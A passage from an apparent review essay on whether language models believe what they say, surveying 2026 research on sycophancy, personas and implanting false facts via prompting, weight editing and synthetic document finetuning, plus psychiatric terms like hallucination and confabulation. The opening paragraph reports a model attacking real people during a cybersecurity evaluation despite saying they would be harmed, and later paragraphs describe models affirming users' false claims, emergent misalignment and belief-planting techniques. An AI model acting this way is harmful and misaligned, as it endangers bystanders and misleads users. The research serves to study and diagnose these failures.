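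Sometimes a model states a false belief that doesn't explain what it did. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the British government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the evaluation in simulation. They found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. A false belief that nobody would get hurt may therefore have played some part, but the attacks did not depend on it.

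### Agreeing with a user

A model may also assert something false because a user keeps asserting it. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, a study posted on a web forum, Luthra (2026) had simulated users press delusional claims over many turns with Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4-Flash and a version of Qwen. The models affirmed claims in these conversations that they criticised correctly when shown them in isolation. The affirmations therefore did not come from a false belief that the models carried into every conversation.

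The models' affirmations of the user's claim might still have come from a belief that formed during the conversation. But when Luthra told a model to be honest, it began to push back, even though the instruction gave it no new evidence about the claim. This counts against such a belief and suggests that the model had been going along with the user. The models were affirming the claim again within a few turns of the user resuming it. Luthra guesses that they were continuing in line with their own earlier approving replies, which would fit the way language models produce text, but did not test this. Most of the interventions involved only Haiku 5.5, some of the samples were small, and some of the ratings were the models' assessments of themselves.

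Other models do not settle on either answer. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which users repeated the same false statement throughout a conversation, for example that a square has five sides. Seven models affirmed such statements in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses. Some switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting the same statement from one exchange to the next. A model that does this does not believe the statement even for the length of the conversation, because its answer in one exchange does not predict its answer in the next.

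### The weights or the conversation

MASK compares a model's neutral answer from one conversation with its answer under pressure from another. A contradiction between them shows a lie only if the same believer gave both answers. If each conversation has a separate believer, the 350°F answer came from a different believer than the one that told a customer 450°F, and only evidence from the sales conversation could show that the latter was lying.

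Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, compare several things that might hold an AI system's beliefs. One is the model, meaning its design and weights. Chalmers rejects this option because a model is an abstract function, does not change during a conversation, and behaves so differently across contexts that no consistent set of beliefs describes it. The last objection is weaker for a single belief than for a whole mind. A model might give contradictory opinions about politics but still say in every conversation about cake that it should be baked at 450°F. It seems natural to attribute that one belief to the weights.

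The computers that run the model are a worse candidate for the believer. A single conversation may begin on a server in New York and continue in Texas, and each chip handles many conversations at once. Chalmers therefore prefers what he calls a *thread*, which lasts as long as the conversation, even if the company switches to a different model halfway through. Beckmann and Butlin prefer the *virtual instance*, which is one model taking part in one conversation, so switching models would mean a different believer.

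Their reason is that more than text connects one step of a conversation to the next. As a model processes each token, it stores lists of numbers that it uses to process later tokens. In an experiment they cite, researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A feature for "rabbit" became active before Claude began writing the new line, which ended with "a starving rabbit". Another model that took over after two words would have to reread the text and compute its own numbers, and it might end the line with "habit". The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that only the transcript connects the steps and that a lasting conversational partner is an illusion, but he does not consider these stored states.

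Suppose the model in case (a) says that cakes bake at 450°F, and the company then passes the conversation to an ordinary model, which corrects the temperature. On Chalmers's view, a single believer has changed its mind without new evidence about baking. Beckmann and Butlin's view is more useful here, because the error was in the weights of the first model, which is no longer running.

Smolin and Wilder, whose equation for credences assumed one hidden number per case, also measured how much credences vary between conversations. They had two models, Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2, reason about the same uncertain question five separate times without asking for a number. They then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. If B is the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) between the five pieces of reasoning, and W is the variance among answers that follow the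 same one, the share of the variation that comes from the reasoning is

B / (B + W)

Shared reasoning typically accounted for about half of the variation in what a model said about one case. Smolin and Wilder also used some of a model's answers to predict others. The predictions were usually better, sometimes by a lot, when both sets of answers followed the same reasoning, but they were still better than chance when the reasoning differed. So the view a model expresses depends partly on its weights, which all its conversations share, and partly on its reasoning in each conversation.

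How much that matters depends on the size of the variation, which the share doesn't measure. For example, a model gave the 70-year-old man an average probability of 0.15 of having kidney disease. Suppose the averages for different pieces of reasoning typically differ from 0.15 by 6 percentage points, and answers after the same reasoning typically differ from their average by another 6. The share is 36/(36 + 36), or 0.5. The model might then have a credence of 0.09 in one conversation and refuse a bet at 9 to 1, but have a credence of 0.21 in another and accept a bet at 4 to 1. If both figures were 0.6 points, the share would still be 0.5, but credences of 0.144 and 0.156 would lead to the same decision on every bet in the experiment. It would then be harmless to speak of what "the model" believes about the patient.

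### Characters

A conversation can also contain more than one character. Someone may trick a polite assistant into behaving like a criminal halfway through, and the same criminal may appear in other conversations. In their account of role play, Shanahan and colleagues attribute beliefs to such characters only in the way that readers attribute them to people in a novel, and they treat the characters as fleeting. Beckmann and Butlin reply that some characters are stable enough to recognise again, and they call these "personas".

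Their main evidence is a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. When researchers trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code, it began giving malicious answers to about half of the unrelated questions they tested. Training on secure code had no such effect. Other researchers found directions in models' activations that control traits like malice. The best explanation seems to be that the training moved the model towards an "evil" character it could already play, rather than teaching it a separate bad answer to each question. Someone who finds that a newly trained model asserts falsehoods should therefore ask whether the training changed what the model takes to be true or which character it plays.

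Probes alone may not answer that question. Beckmann and Butlin cite a 2026 result by Lampinen and colleagues, who found that whether an internal direction marks a claim as true or false depends on the persona the model adopts. A probe that marks 450°F as true while the model plays a chef may be detecting the chef's opinion. By contrast, in the experiment on historical characters described earlier, instructions alone changed the model very little internally. Both findings can be right if the effect depends on how deeply a character is established, so researchers should take probe readings with and without the character.

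According to the philosopher Fintan Mallory's fictionalism, people who treat a chatbot as a speaker are playing a game of make-believe with its output as a prop, as children might pretend that a tree stump is a bear. The output has meaning only within the game, but people can still learn from it. Mallory would presumably say that "the chatbot believes that cakes bake at 450°F" is also true only within the game. Even so, he could grant that the error in case (a) recurs whichever game the user plays, while the error in case (d) disappears once the chef is no longer part of the game.

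The disagreement about what a believer is doesn't have to end before someone can describe a particular error accurately. It is usually enough to find out where the error recurs:

| Where the error belongs | What to look for | Cake example |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | The same wrong answer in fresh conversations, whichever character the model plays | (a), further training on false documents |
| One conversation | A steady wrong answer, even in tasks that give no reason to play along, but the right answer in a fresh conversation | (b), if the model takes the instruction as news |
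| A character | A wrong answer that comes and goes with the character, in any conversation | (d), the television chef |

Gemini's claim to be Qwen belongs in the second row. It would be false to say that the model Google trained believes it is Qwen, but Gemini may well believe this during a conversation that began with that instruction.

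## Applying the three criteria to models trained on false facts

When an ordinary chatbot gives a wrong answer, it is often unclear whether the error came from its training, the conversation or chance. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a known falsehood in a model. Slocum and colleagues, who planted the false cake temperature, used three methods to plant 24 such claims. They then measured what they call belief depth, or how closely a planted claim behaves like something the model learned in its original training.

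### Twenty-four claims and three ways to plant them

The claims came in four grades of plausibility. Nine were egregious, meaning that they contradict basic knowledge. According to one of them, Isaac Newton discovered that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, when it actually weakens with the square. The cake claim was in this group too, and its recipe also called for frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract. Five claims were subtle technical errors, such as that Roman concrete absorbs methane from the air. Another five concerned events from before the model's training data ended. One was that Kansas voters approved a 2022 amendment removing abortion rights from the state constitution, which they in fact rejected. The last five concerned later events, so the model had learned nothing that contradicted them. (At least one of these, the shooting of two Minnesota lawmakers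 in June 2025, really happened, so a model that absorbed it would have gained a true belief.)

For each claim, Slocum and colleagues prepared a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. This let them address awkward questions, such as whether a different law of gravity would change the length of the year. They then tried to plant the descriptions in the model Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time.

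Their simplest method was prompting, as in case (b). Claude wrote 20 highly persuasive sets of instructions for each claim, and the researchers used whichever set worked best.

The researchers also edited the weights directly with AlphaEdit. This technique treats part of one layer as a lookup table, in which "the optimal temperature for cake baking" retrieves "350F". It changes the weights so that the same phrase retrieves "450F", while disturbing the layer's handling of ordinary Wikipedia text as little as possible. AlphaEdit can only change short associations like this one, so they had to break each description into many single-sentence edits.

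The third method was synthetic document finetuning, as in case (a). A language model wrote 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, all consistent with the false description. The researchers put a special tag at the start of each document and trained Llama on these documents together with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the tag and the web pages, the finetuned model tended to bring up the planted claim in unrelated conversations.

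### Using a claim, defending it and representing it

The first measure, generality, is whether a model uses the false claim in tasks that never mention it. For the claim about cakes, the tasks included writing code for a smart oven, advising on safety in a commercial bakery, and estimating how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot they run their ovens. Another language model judged whether each reply matched the false claim or the truth, and the researchers left out ambiguous replies.

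The prompted and finetuned models used most of the planted claims, though they used the egregious ones less. The edited models mostly did not use the planted claims. One subtle claim was that financial traders are unconsciously drawn to prices that follow the Fibonacci sequence. When a user asked whether a finance degree should include more psychology, the finetuned model recommended it and cited the invented research of a "Dr. Elena Marconi". The prompted model gave nearly the same answer. The edited model weighed both options without mentioning Fibonacci.

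Prompted and finetuned models differed on the second measure, robustness. In one test, the researchers told each model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer according to what it actually believed. The model with the Kansas claim in its instructions correctly answered that voters had defeated the amendment. The model finetuned on the claim repeated that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. In other tests, the models had to find the error in a text that contained the claim, or defend the claim for four turns against a second model. Prompted models often abandoned the claim. Finetuned models usually maintained it, though much less reliably when it was egregious. Some tried to persuade their opponent with details from the planted description.

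More reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues finetuned Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, on six of the claims and had it write up to about 1,200 tokens of critical reasoning. It changed its position in at most about 10% of cases. In one reasoning trace about baking cakes, it noted that 350°F is commonly recommended but still settled on 450°F. The researchers suggest that training may not reward models for using their reasoning to question what they already believe.

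Models abandoned the planted claim much more often when they seemed to find the true account through a web search than when they were given arguments against it. But search results that supported the falsehood also easily swayed the unmodified Llama. The finetuned model's reversal therefore shows mainly that search results strongly influence these models, not that the planted belief was weak.

For the third measure, internal representation, the researchers trained truth probes on 200 simple statements, such as one about whether a named airline is a company, and then applied the probes to the planted claims. A claim passed only if the probe classified the false answer as true *and* the true answer as false. Most claims passed in both the prompted and the finetuned models, but the most egregious ones did not.

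Slocum and colleagues also ran a stricter test. They planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects on which they had planted nothing. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. They explain that if the probe succeeds, this suggests the model still represents the planted falsehoods differently from truths. The probe recognised most of the planted falsehoods as false. In the finetuned model, it failed on all the claims about events after the training data ended and on three of the five about earlier events.

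A probe can detect a difference that isn't disbelief. The false documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do, and the strict probe seems to have relied partly on whether a claim was "normal". Slocum and colleagues may have read too much into their results when they wrote that the prompted model "knows" its claims are false. Their behavioural tests support that statement, but their standard probes classified most of those claims as true.

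The plausibility of the false claim mattered throughout. The best predictor of whether finetuning would work was the probability the unmodified model gave to the false answer in a multiple-choice question, which accounted for about 60% of the variation on most measures. The finetuned model's scores for the most recent events leave out refusals, so they overstate how often it asserted the planted claim. It declined to answer about 20% of open questions on these events, so a score of 90% on the rest would mean it asserted the claim in only about 72% of its replies.

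### Whether the finetuned model is only pretending

The strongest reason to doubt measures of this kind is that a model could pass them by pretending to hold the belief. The forum post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* describes a partial replication of an earlier study that used four similar measures. A version of Llama finetuned to believe that honey spoils scored between 48% and 78% on them. The ordinary Llama, told to pretend that honey spoils, scored 100% on all four.

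Slocum and colleagues ran the same kind of check. Their pretending model also did well on ordinary questions but badly when told to scrutinise its own reasoning. It was much less willing than the finetuned model to assert subtle falsehoods, or false versions of past events, when doing so would harm someone. This suggests that the finetuned model was not pretending, but harm is an imperfect test. The forum post reports that a similar test, using a false claim about drinking bleach, did not distinguish the models as expected, perhaps because the finetuned one had not learned the claim well. It also describes DeepSeek R1 complying with a harmful request while noting in its reasoning that the setting was fictional.

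In another, more convincing experiment, Slocum and colleagues finetuned a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that a false description was true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer asserted the claim. So a model that learns a falsehood as a pretence seems to keep it out of its ordinary answers, unlike the models finetuned on documents.

Yet those models did not learn from the documents as a careful reader would. When the researchers began every document with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false, the training still worked for all but the egregious claims. *Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result for documents that flagged their own claims as false. According to *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, a news report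 on that work, one model's response was that the singer Ed Sheeran would easily beat an amateur sprinter. Even when the documents gave specific corrections, such as the name of the real winner of the 2024 Olympic 100 metres, the average belief rate across six claims was still 39.9%.

These results count against attributing the belief under Lewis's form of charity, because few people would believe a claim after reading 40,000 documents that all warned it was false. But the main experiments by Slocum and colleagues used no such warnings, so the planted beliefs were a reasonable response to the text. In an online discussion of *Negation Neglect*, one commenter argued that document finetuning works for surprising reasons and may therefore stop working on future models.

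### What other researchers found in 2026

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) repeated several of the tests on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. They finetuned 25 copies, each on one false claim, and these copies again resisted challenge better than a model with the claim in its prompt. They also improved the measure of generality by counting only replies that used the claim without naming the prompt as its source. Qwen without this finetuning then scored close to zero, because when it went along with a claim in its prompt, it almost always named the prompt as the source.

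Sutradhar and Roger then tried to build a single model that would believe whatever they put in a marked part of its prompt. They finetuned it on documents about many different claims, with each document preceded by the claim it was about. On simple questions about claims it had never seen, the model's belief rate rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000. Further training rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt, which raised the rate again. They point out that this made the measure harder to trust, since the model may have learned to stop mentioning the prompt without believing the claim any more firmly.

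For this reason, they also used a tool that translates a model's activations into words. When the ordinary Qwen had a false claim in its prompt, words like "false" and "wrong" appeared more often than when it did not. In the models finetuned on a single false claim, these words appeared more often for other falsehoods but not for the one they had learned. The result for the ordinary Qwen conflicts with Slocum and colleagues' finding that standard probes classified most false claims given in a prompt as true. The two teams used different models and tools, and the ordinary Qwen was processing text that another model had written, so it is hard to say which result is more reliable.

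Finetuning on a single claim also left the models worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a fictional "Ondari River". What looks like a new belief may therefore partly be a general decline in this ability. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes another side effect, a bias in the models' activations towards the planted subject. Using fewer false documents, or mixing in unrelated text, reduced this bias but also affected how strongly the models seemed to believe the claim.

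Other teams have had less success getting models to use what they learned. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, report that their models often recalled a planted claim when asked about it but ignored it in tasks where it should have mattered. To fix this, they removed the tag and sometimes the ordinary web pages, and wrote documents that more closely resembled the tasks. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the attitudes models expressed when asked directly, but not their behaviour in other tasks. Those subjects are closer to matters of opinion than the Kansas vote is, which may explain some of the difference. A model that answers questions as if a planted claim were true will not necessarily act on that claim.

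### Verdicts on four models

The table applies the three criteria to four of the models that Slocum and colleagues studied.

| Model | Interpretationism | Representationalism | Dispositionalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with the Kansas claim | Probably no belief. "It knows the real result but follows its instructions" predicts more of what it does. | Unclear. Standard probes classify most such claims as true, but the model may only accept them. | In between, closer to no. It uses the claim but drops it when questioned. |
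| Edited to hold a claim | No belief. The attribution predicts very little. | No belief, as far as the probes show. | No belief. It repeats fragments of the claim at most. |
| Finetuned on the Kansas claim | Belief. | Probably a belief, but nobody has tested whether the model uses the state the probes detect. | Belief. It uses the claim and defends it. |
| Finetuned on inverse-cube gravity | Depends on the task. The attribution predicts its calculations but not its criticism. | Probably no belief, or two conflicting representations. | In between. |

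By all three criteria, the edited model does not hold the false belief. That result applies only to AlphaEdit used on long, detailed descriptions, and a single edit to one simple fact might work better. The criteria also mostly support the conclusion that the model finetuned on the Kansas claim believes it, although a strict representationalist would still want evidence from intervening on its activations.

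The three criteria give different results for the prompted model because they treat its change of answer differently. An interpretationist looks for one explanation that covers both answers. If the model believes that voters rejected the amendment and wants to follow its instructions, it should say that the amendment passed and then, when told to say what it really believes, that the amendment had failed. A dispositionalist can say that the same behaviour partly matches the stereotype of a believer. A representationalist needs to know what was happening inside the model while it gave the first answer, and the evidence on this is mixed.

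The gravity model is the hardest to judge. It used the false inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, and the law even affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when asked to criticise a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false. The request implied that the text contained an error, so the model may just have picked the most likely candidate. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model finetuned on the Kansas claim received the same kind of request and failed to find the error. The gravity model must still have had access to the correct law.

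An interpretationist can't explain all of this with a single belief about gravity, unless the model also has some reason to calculate with a law it rejects. A dispositionalist would call this an in-between case, like Geraldine, who is sure that her son doesn't smoke but stops being sure when he comes home late. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would expect to find two conflicting representations, one for each law. The stricter probes classified most of the egregious claims as false, which suggests that the correct law survived in some form, but nobody has shown which representation the model uses when it calculates.

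### Whether the three measures match the three criteria

Generality, robustness and internal representation do not match the three criteria one to one. Generality and robustness are both evidence about behaviour, so they matter to both interpretationists and dispositionalists. A dispositionalist can use them almost unchanged, since they cover much of what Schwitzgebel requires for belief\*. An interpretationist also has to compare the belief with other explanations, such as pretence. Generality and robustness are not enough for this comparison by themselves, and the evidence for it comes from the experiments with pretending models.

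The third measure corresponds more closely to representationalism, but only in part. The probes test whether a state in the model marks planted claims the same way it marks known truths, and the researchers checked that the probes also worked on other sets of simple statements. These tests cover some of what Herrmann and Levinstein mean by accuracy and uniformity, but not their requirement that the model use the state.

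High robustness isn't always a sign of belief. Friedman and Duede argue that beliefs respond to evidence. A model that kept repeating the Kansas claim after reading the official results would score well for robustness but look less like a believer. Tests of robustness should therefore distinguish pressure from evidence, and count only resistance to pressure in favour of belief.

### What to write in a report

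Anyone reporting a false answer can match the wording to the evidence. Here p stands for the false proposition.

- "It output p" needs only a record of the answer. This is the right wording for a single reply that nobody has followed up.
- "It takes p to be true in this conversation" requires the model to give p consistently when someone rewords the question, and to rely on p in a task where neither playing along nor misleading anyone would serve a purpose. The model should also keep to p when someone tells it to stop playing any role. Gemini's claim to be Qwen comes close to meeting this standard. The model prompted with the Kansas claim doesn't, because it gave the true result when asked what it actually believed.
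- "It believes p" requires the same pattern in fresh conversations where nothing in the context states p. The model should use p in tasks that don't mention it and keep to it under pressure that brings no new evidence. The tester should also have looked for signs of lying and pretence. Probe results that agree make the claim stronger, and a representationalist would insist on them.

When the results are mixed, it is better to describe them than to pick one of these phrases. "It calculates with an inverse-cube law but rejects that law when asked to criticise it" is more informative than "it believes" or "it doesn't believe". The cake model may need a similar description. When Slocum and colleagues showed finetuned models the full true and false descriptions side by side, the models did not often choose the false one for egregious claims, the group that includes the cake. A model that puts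 450°F in every recipe might still choose 350°F in that comparison, and a tester who finds this should report it.

The best criterion also depends on what the report is for. Interpretationism is usually the most helpful for predicting what a model will do in a new situation, because a belief and an aim together imply an action. A model that believes the Kansas claim and wants to help a historian will presumably put the wrong result in a timeline. For a model like the gravity one, however, a dispositional record of when it uses each law will give better predictions.

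Representationalism is more useful for judging honesty, because a consistent liar can behave exactly like a sincere speaker. But the evidence must come from the situation being judged. If the gravity model gives a student the inverse-cube law, a probe reading from a different conversation, in which it criticised the law, won't show whether it was lying to the student. Smith and colleagues think that whether a belief holds across contexts depends mostly on its content rather than on how the model acquired it.

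A dispositional record is the best place to start when choosing a repair, because it shows whether the error appears in fresh conversations or only with certain instructions. Whoever makes the repair should then repeat all the tests, since a model trained on a false inverse-cube law of gravity might stop stating the law but still use it in calculations.

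## What delusion, hallucination and confabulation mean in people and in machines

People usually call a chatbot's mistake a "hallucination", though some researchers prefer "confabulation" and a few use "delusion". All three words come from psychiatry, where they imply different things about belief. Someone who applies one of them to a language model may therefore be unintentionally taking a position on whether the model believes its answer.

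### The clinical meanings

A hallucination is an experience that resembles perception but has no external stimulus, according to the definition that *Factors affecting hallucinations in patients with delirium* takes from the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. The person may or may not believe what the experience suggests. A man who hears a voice in an empty room may conclude somebody is hiding there, but some people with failing eyesight see small figures on the lawn and know the lawn is empty.

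A delusion is a belief by definition. The DSM-5-TR, the revised edition of the DSM-5, describes delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence", as quoted in *I was trying to save the world*, a study of Western Buddhist meditators. The belief must also seem implausible to others from the same culture, so ordinary religious faith doesn't count. The DSM-5's glossary adds that a delusion is false, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) points out that some delusions are true. For example, a man may be convinced on absurd grounds that his wife is unfaithful when she is in fact having an affair.

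Confabulation is giving a false account without intending to deceive, often to fill a gap in memory. When a doctor asks about yesterday, a patient with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that usually follows years of heavy drinking, may describe a busy day at the office despite having spent the past month in hospital. In a 1972 paper, N. Berlyne defined confabulation as a falsification of memory in someone who is fully conscious and has amnesia from a physical cause. The philosopher William Hirstein's broader definition, in *Brain Fiction* (2005), doesn't mention memory. On his account, people confabulate when they confidently claim something that they believe on poor grounds, and don't realise that the grounds are poor although they should.

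De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, likewise note that people who confabulate typically believe their memories are accurate. So a confabulation usually expresses a belief, but the patient may have had no view about yesterday until the doctor asked.

The categories also overlap. After a stroke paralysed the left side of a woman known as FD, she insisted that she could walk and clap her hands. The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran used her case to explain both delusions and confabulations.

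### Whether delusions are beliefs

Most psychologists and psychiatrists agree with the manual that delusions are beliefs, but some philosophers don't. Their reasons would apply equally to a language model. In *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions*, Bortolotti and Miyazono (2015) examine two of these philosophers' arguments and find neither convincing.

One argument that delusions are not beliefs is that beliefs respond to evidence and delusions do not. A young woman with the Cotard delusion (that one is dead or has no body) agreed that dead people don't usually move or talk and that she was doing both, but she still maintained that she was dead. Bortolotti and Miyazono accept that most delusions resist evidence, though a person's conviction can rise and fall, but they reply that many ordinary beliefs resist it too, such as prejudices, superstitions and people's opinions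 of their own talents. Responding to evidence may be an ideal that many beliefs fall short of. If so, a model that kept asserting the planted Kansas claim after reading the official results might still believe it, but irrationally. Friedman and Duede would count its persistence against belief.

The other argument is that beliefs guide action and delusions do not. One woman claimed to be the queen but didn't behave like royalty, and one man accused the nurses of trying to poison him but ate the food they gave him. Psychiatrists call this double bookkeeping. It is far from universal, since people have moved to another city or given up their jobs because of a delusion. One man, who believed he had a second head belonging to his wife's gynaecologist, tried to shoot it off. When a delusion doesn't lead to action, Bortolotti and Miyazono suspect that the person lacks motivation, which is common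 in schizophrenia. That may explain why the woman didn't behave like royalty, but it explains less well why the man ate food he thought was poisoned.

Gregory Currie proposes instead that people with delusions imagine something and mistake the imagining for a belief. What someone imagines needn't fit with what she believes or affect what she does. This would explain why one woman said in a single interview both that her husband had died four years earlier and that he was a patient in the same hospital as her. According to the blog post *Imagination and delusion*, the view's main attraction is that it explains the mismatch between what patients say and how they behave. The view has more trouble explaining the man who shot at his second head, because he acted on his delusion.

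In *Mad Belief?*, Schwitzgebel (2012) applies his dispositional account of belief to delusions and places at least some of them between believing and not believing. He imagines Daiyu, whose supposed belief that pearls are white makes her flush on the left side of her body when she is on the telephone, and makes her say "seventeen" when someone asks her for a number between one and twenty. He argues that this could not be a belief that pearls are white, because it does nothing that such a belief does. Real delusions do some of what beliefs do, so on his view there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether a man with the delusion that his food is poisoned believes that it is.

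Part of this dispute is about how to use the word "belief". If it covers only states that respond to evidence and guide action, people have far fewer beliefs than we usually suppose. Bortolotti and Miyazono point out that attributing a delusion to someone often helps others understand and predict that person's behavior, which is the interpretationist's reason for attributing any belief. Whichever standard we choose, we should apply it to people and models alike. The model that calculates with an inverse-cube law of gravity but rejects that law in someone else's text shows something like double bookkeeping. If that shows the model doesn't believe the law, it also shows the man doesn't believe his food is poisoned.

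### An odd experience and a failure to reject its explanation

Two-factor theories try to explain how delusions arise. The standard example is the Capgras delusion, in which someone believes that an impostor has replaced a loved one. Most people's bodies react more strongly to a familiar face than to a stranger's, even if they don't notice the reaction. The bodies of people with the Capgras delusion don't. A man with the delusion therefore sees a woman who looks exactly like his wife but feels none of the usual familiarity, and her being an impostor would explain why.

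The odd experience can't be the whole cause, because people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, also lack the difference in their reactions but don't develop the delusion. Two-factor theorists infer that something else must also go wrong. In their view, the experience explains why the delusion is about an impostor, and a failure to reject that idea explains why the man has a delusion at all.

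They disagree about what this failure is. Max Coltheart and colleagues think it is reasonable for the man to adopt the impostor idea at first, because the idea fits his experience so well. In their view, he goes wrong by keeping it as the evidence against it builds up. Ryan McKay objects that the idea is too improbable to adopt in the first place. Bayes' theorem shows why:

odds after the experience = odds before × P(experience | impostor) / P(experience | wife)

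If the odds against an impostor were a million to one beforehand, and the missing familiarity is a thousand times more probable with an impostor than with his wife, the odds against an impostor are still a thousand to one. McKay therefore suggests that people with the delusion are biased towards whatever best explains their experience, however improbable it was to begin with.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes one-factor theories, which hold that only the experiences of people with delusions are unusual and that their reasoning is within the normal range. Prediction-error theories, another rival, start from how the brain registers surprise. In one brain-imaging study, people learned which foods caused allergic reactions. In most people, a region of the right prefrontal cortex was much more active when a prediction failed than when it came true, but in people with delusions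 the difference was smaller. If the brain treats trivial events as surprising, they may seem to need an explanation, which a delusion can supply. Bortolotti and Miyazono think this account is compatible with the two-factor theory.

Language models don't have feelings of familiarity that could go missing, but the two-factor theory still separates two useful questions about any false belief, where it came from and why the believer didn't reject it. In case (a), the wrong cake temperature came from the false documents. As for why the model didn't reject it, models can absorb claims even from documents that warn that the claims are false. This is a little like the second factor, but most people can reject an absurd explanation, while a model may never have had such a check on what it learns in training.

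Calling the model in (a) deluded would still be misleading. All the documents about cakes agreed on 450°F, so the model is more like someone who has picked up a belief that everyone around her shares, and the manual doesn't count such beliefs as delusions. Models with planted beliefs also often gave them up when a web search seemed to show the truth.

### Which word fits a chatbot's mistake

In machine learning, "hallucination" originally meant filling in details that a program's input didn't support, which was sometimes the program's purpose (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*). The word is now used for almost any falsehood. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) applies it to fluent text that is factually inaccurate or that external evidence does not support. That definition covers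 all five ways a chatbot might come to say that cakes bake at 450°F, including lying.

Doctors were among the first to object. AuntMinnie's *Does ChatGPT really hallucinate?* reports that in August 2023 the psychiatrist Joseph Thornton recommended "confabulation" in a letter to a medical journal. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, made the case at more length. They argued that a language model has no sensory experiences and so can't mistake one for reality. It makes things up, much as a confabulating patient does. They also liked the word because, in their view, it does not imply consciousness. (They went on to compare a language model to the left half of a brain working without the right, with human supervisors supplying the missing judgement, but this is a loose metaphor.)

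They are right about perception, but "confabulation" isn't neutral either, because a confabulator, unlike a liar, is sincere. Saying that a chatbot confabulated doesn't imply that it perceived anything, but it does imply that it wasn't trying to mislead and perhaps that it took its answer to be true. Neither implication holds for the oven seller's chatbot in case (e).

De Boer and colleagues keep both words but apply them to different machines. They use "hallucination" for speech-recognition programs such as OpenAI's Whisper, which turns recorded speech into text. When a recording is silent or unclear, Whisper sometimes inserts words that nobody said. Similarly, people who hallucinate voices are more likely than others to hear words in ambiguous sounds. De Boer and colleagues stress that the likeness is only in behaviour, since Whisper calculates which text is probable and doesn't hear anything.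 But Whisper's errors do misrepresent an input, which makes the comparison with perception more apt. By the same reasoning, if a chatbot is shown a photograph of an empty garden and describes a dog in it, its error is more like a hallucination than a confabulation.

De Boer and colleagues prefer "confabulation" for errors in answering questions, but they call a chatbot misinformed if it repeats a falsehood that it learned from its training data. "Misinformed" is probably the best everyday description of the model in (a). The model in (c), which produces a temperature because someone asked for one, is closer to the patient who describes his day at the office.

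In *Borrowing Carefully*, a letter to *NEJM AI*, Vannacci (2026) agrees that "hallucination" wrongly implies an error of perception, and divides confabulation into ordinary and delusional kinds. If "delusional" keeps its clinical meaning, the two kinds differ in whether the error persists despite contrary evidence. The difference matters to a doctor who corrects a chatbot about a dose, because a delusional error might persist after the correction.

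### One word for opposite errors

Research papers on these errors are inconsistent too. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed text-focused papers with "hallucination" in their titles from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors, and 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty that a model expresses, but only four said their own work had done so.

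"Confabulation" is more confusing, because two groups use it for nearly opposite things. Farquhar and colleagues use it for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they depend on something irrelevant, such as the random draw of words. In their example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. They exclude errors that a model makes consistently because it learned them from its training data.

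Kim and colleagues take a question that a model has answered wrongly and ask it again with different wordings, instructions and amounts of randomness. If any of the new answers is right, they call the error a semantic illusion. If all are wrong but at least one expresses uncertainty, they call it expressed uncertainty. They call the error a confabulation only if every answer is wrong and none expresses uncertainty. By these definitions, the error about sotorasib is a semantic illusion. Yarin Gal co-wrote both papers.

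The name "semantic illusion" comes from research on people. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Kim and colleagues don't count this error as a confabulation, because the person has the relevant knowledge, but De Boer and colleagues use the same question as an example of one.

These differences affect what "confabulation" implies about belief. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses the word much as Farquhar and colleagues do, and takes a model's incompatible answers as a sign that it has no stable belief. A confabulation in Kim and colleagues' sense may or may not be a firm false belief. Suppose a model confidently answers 450°F, 375°F and 400°F to different wordings of the cake question, and never 350°F. It is always wrong, so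 Kim and colleagues would say that it confabulates, even though it hasn't settled on any temperature.

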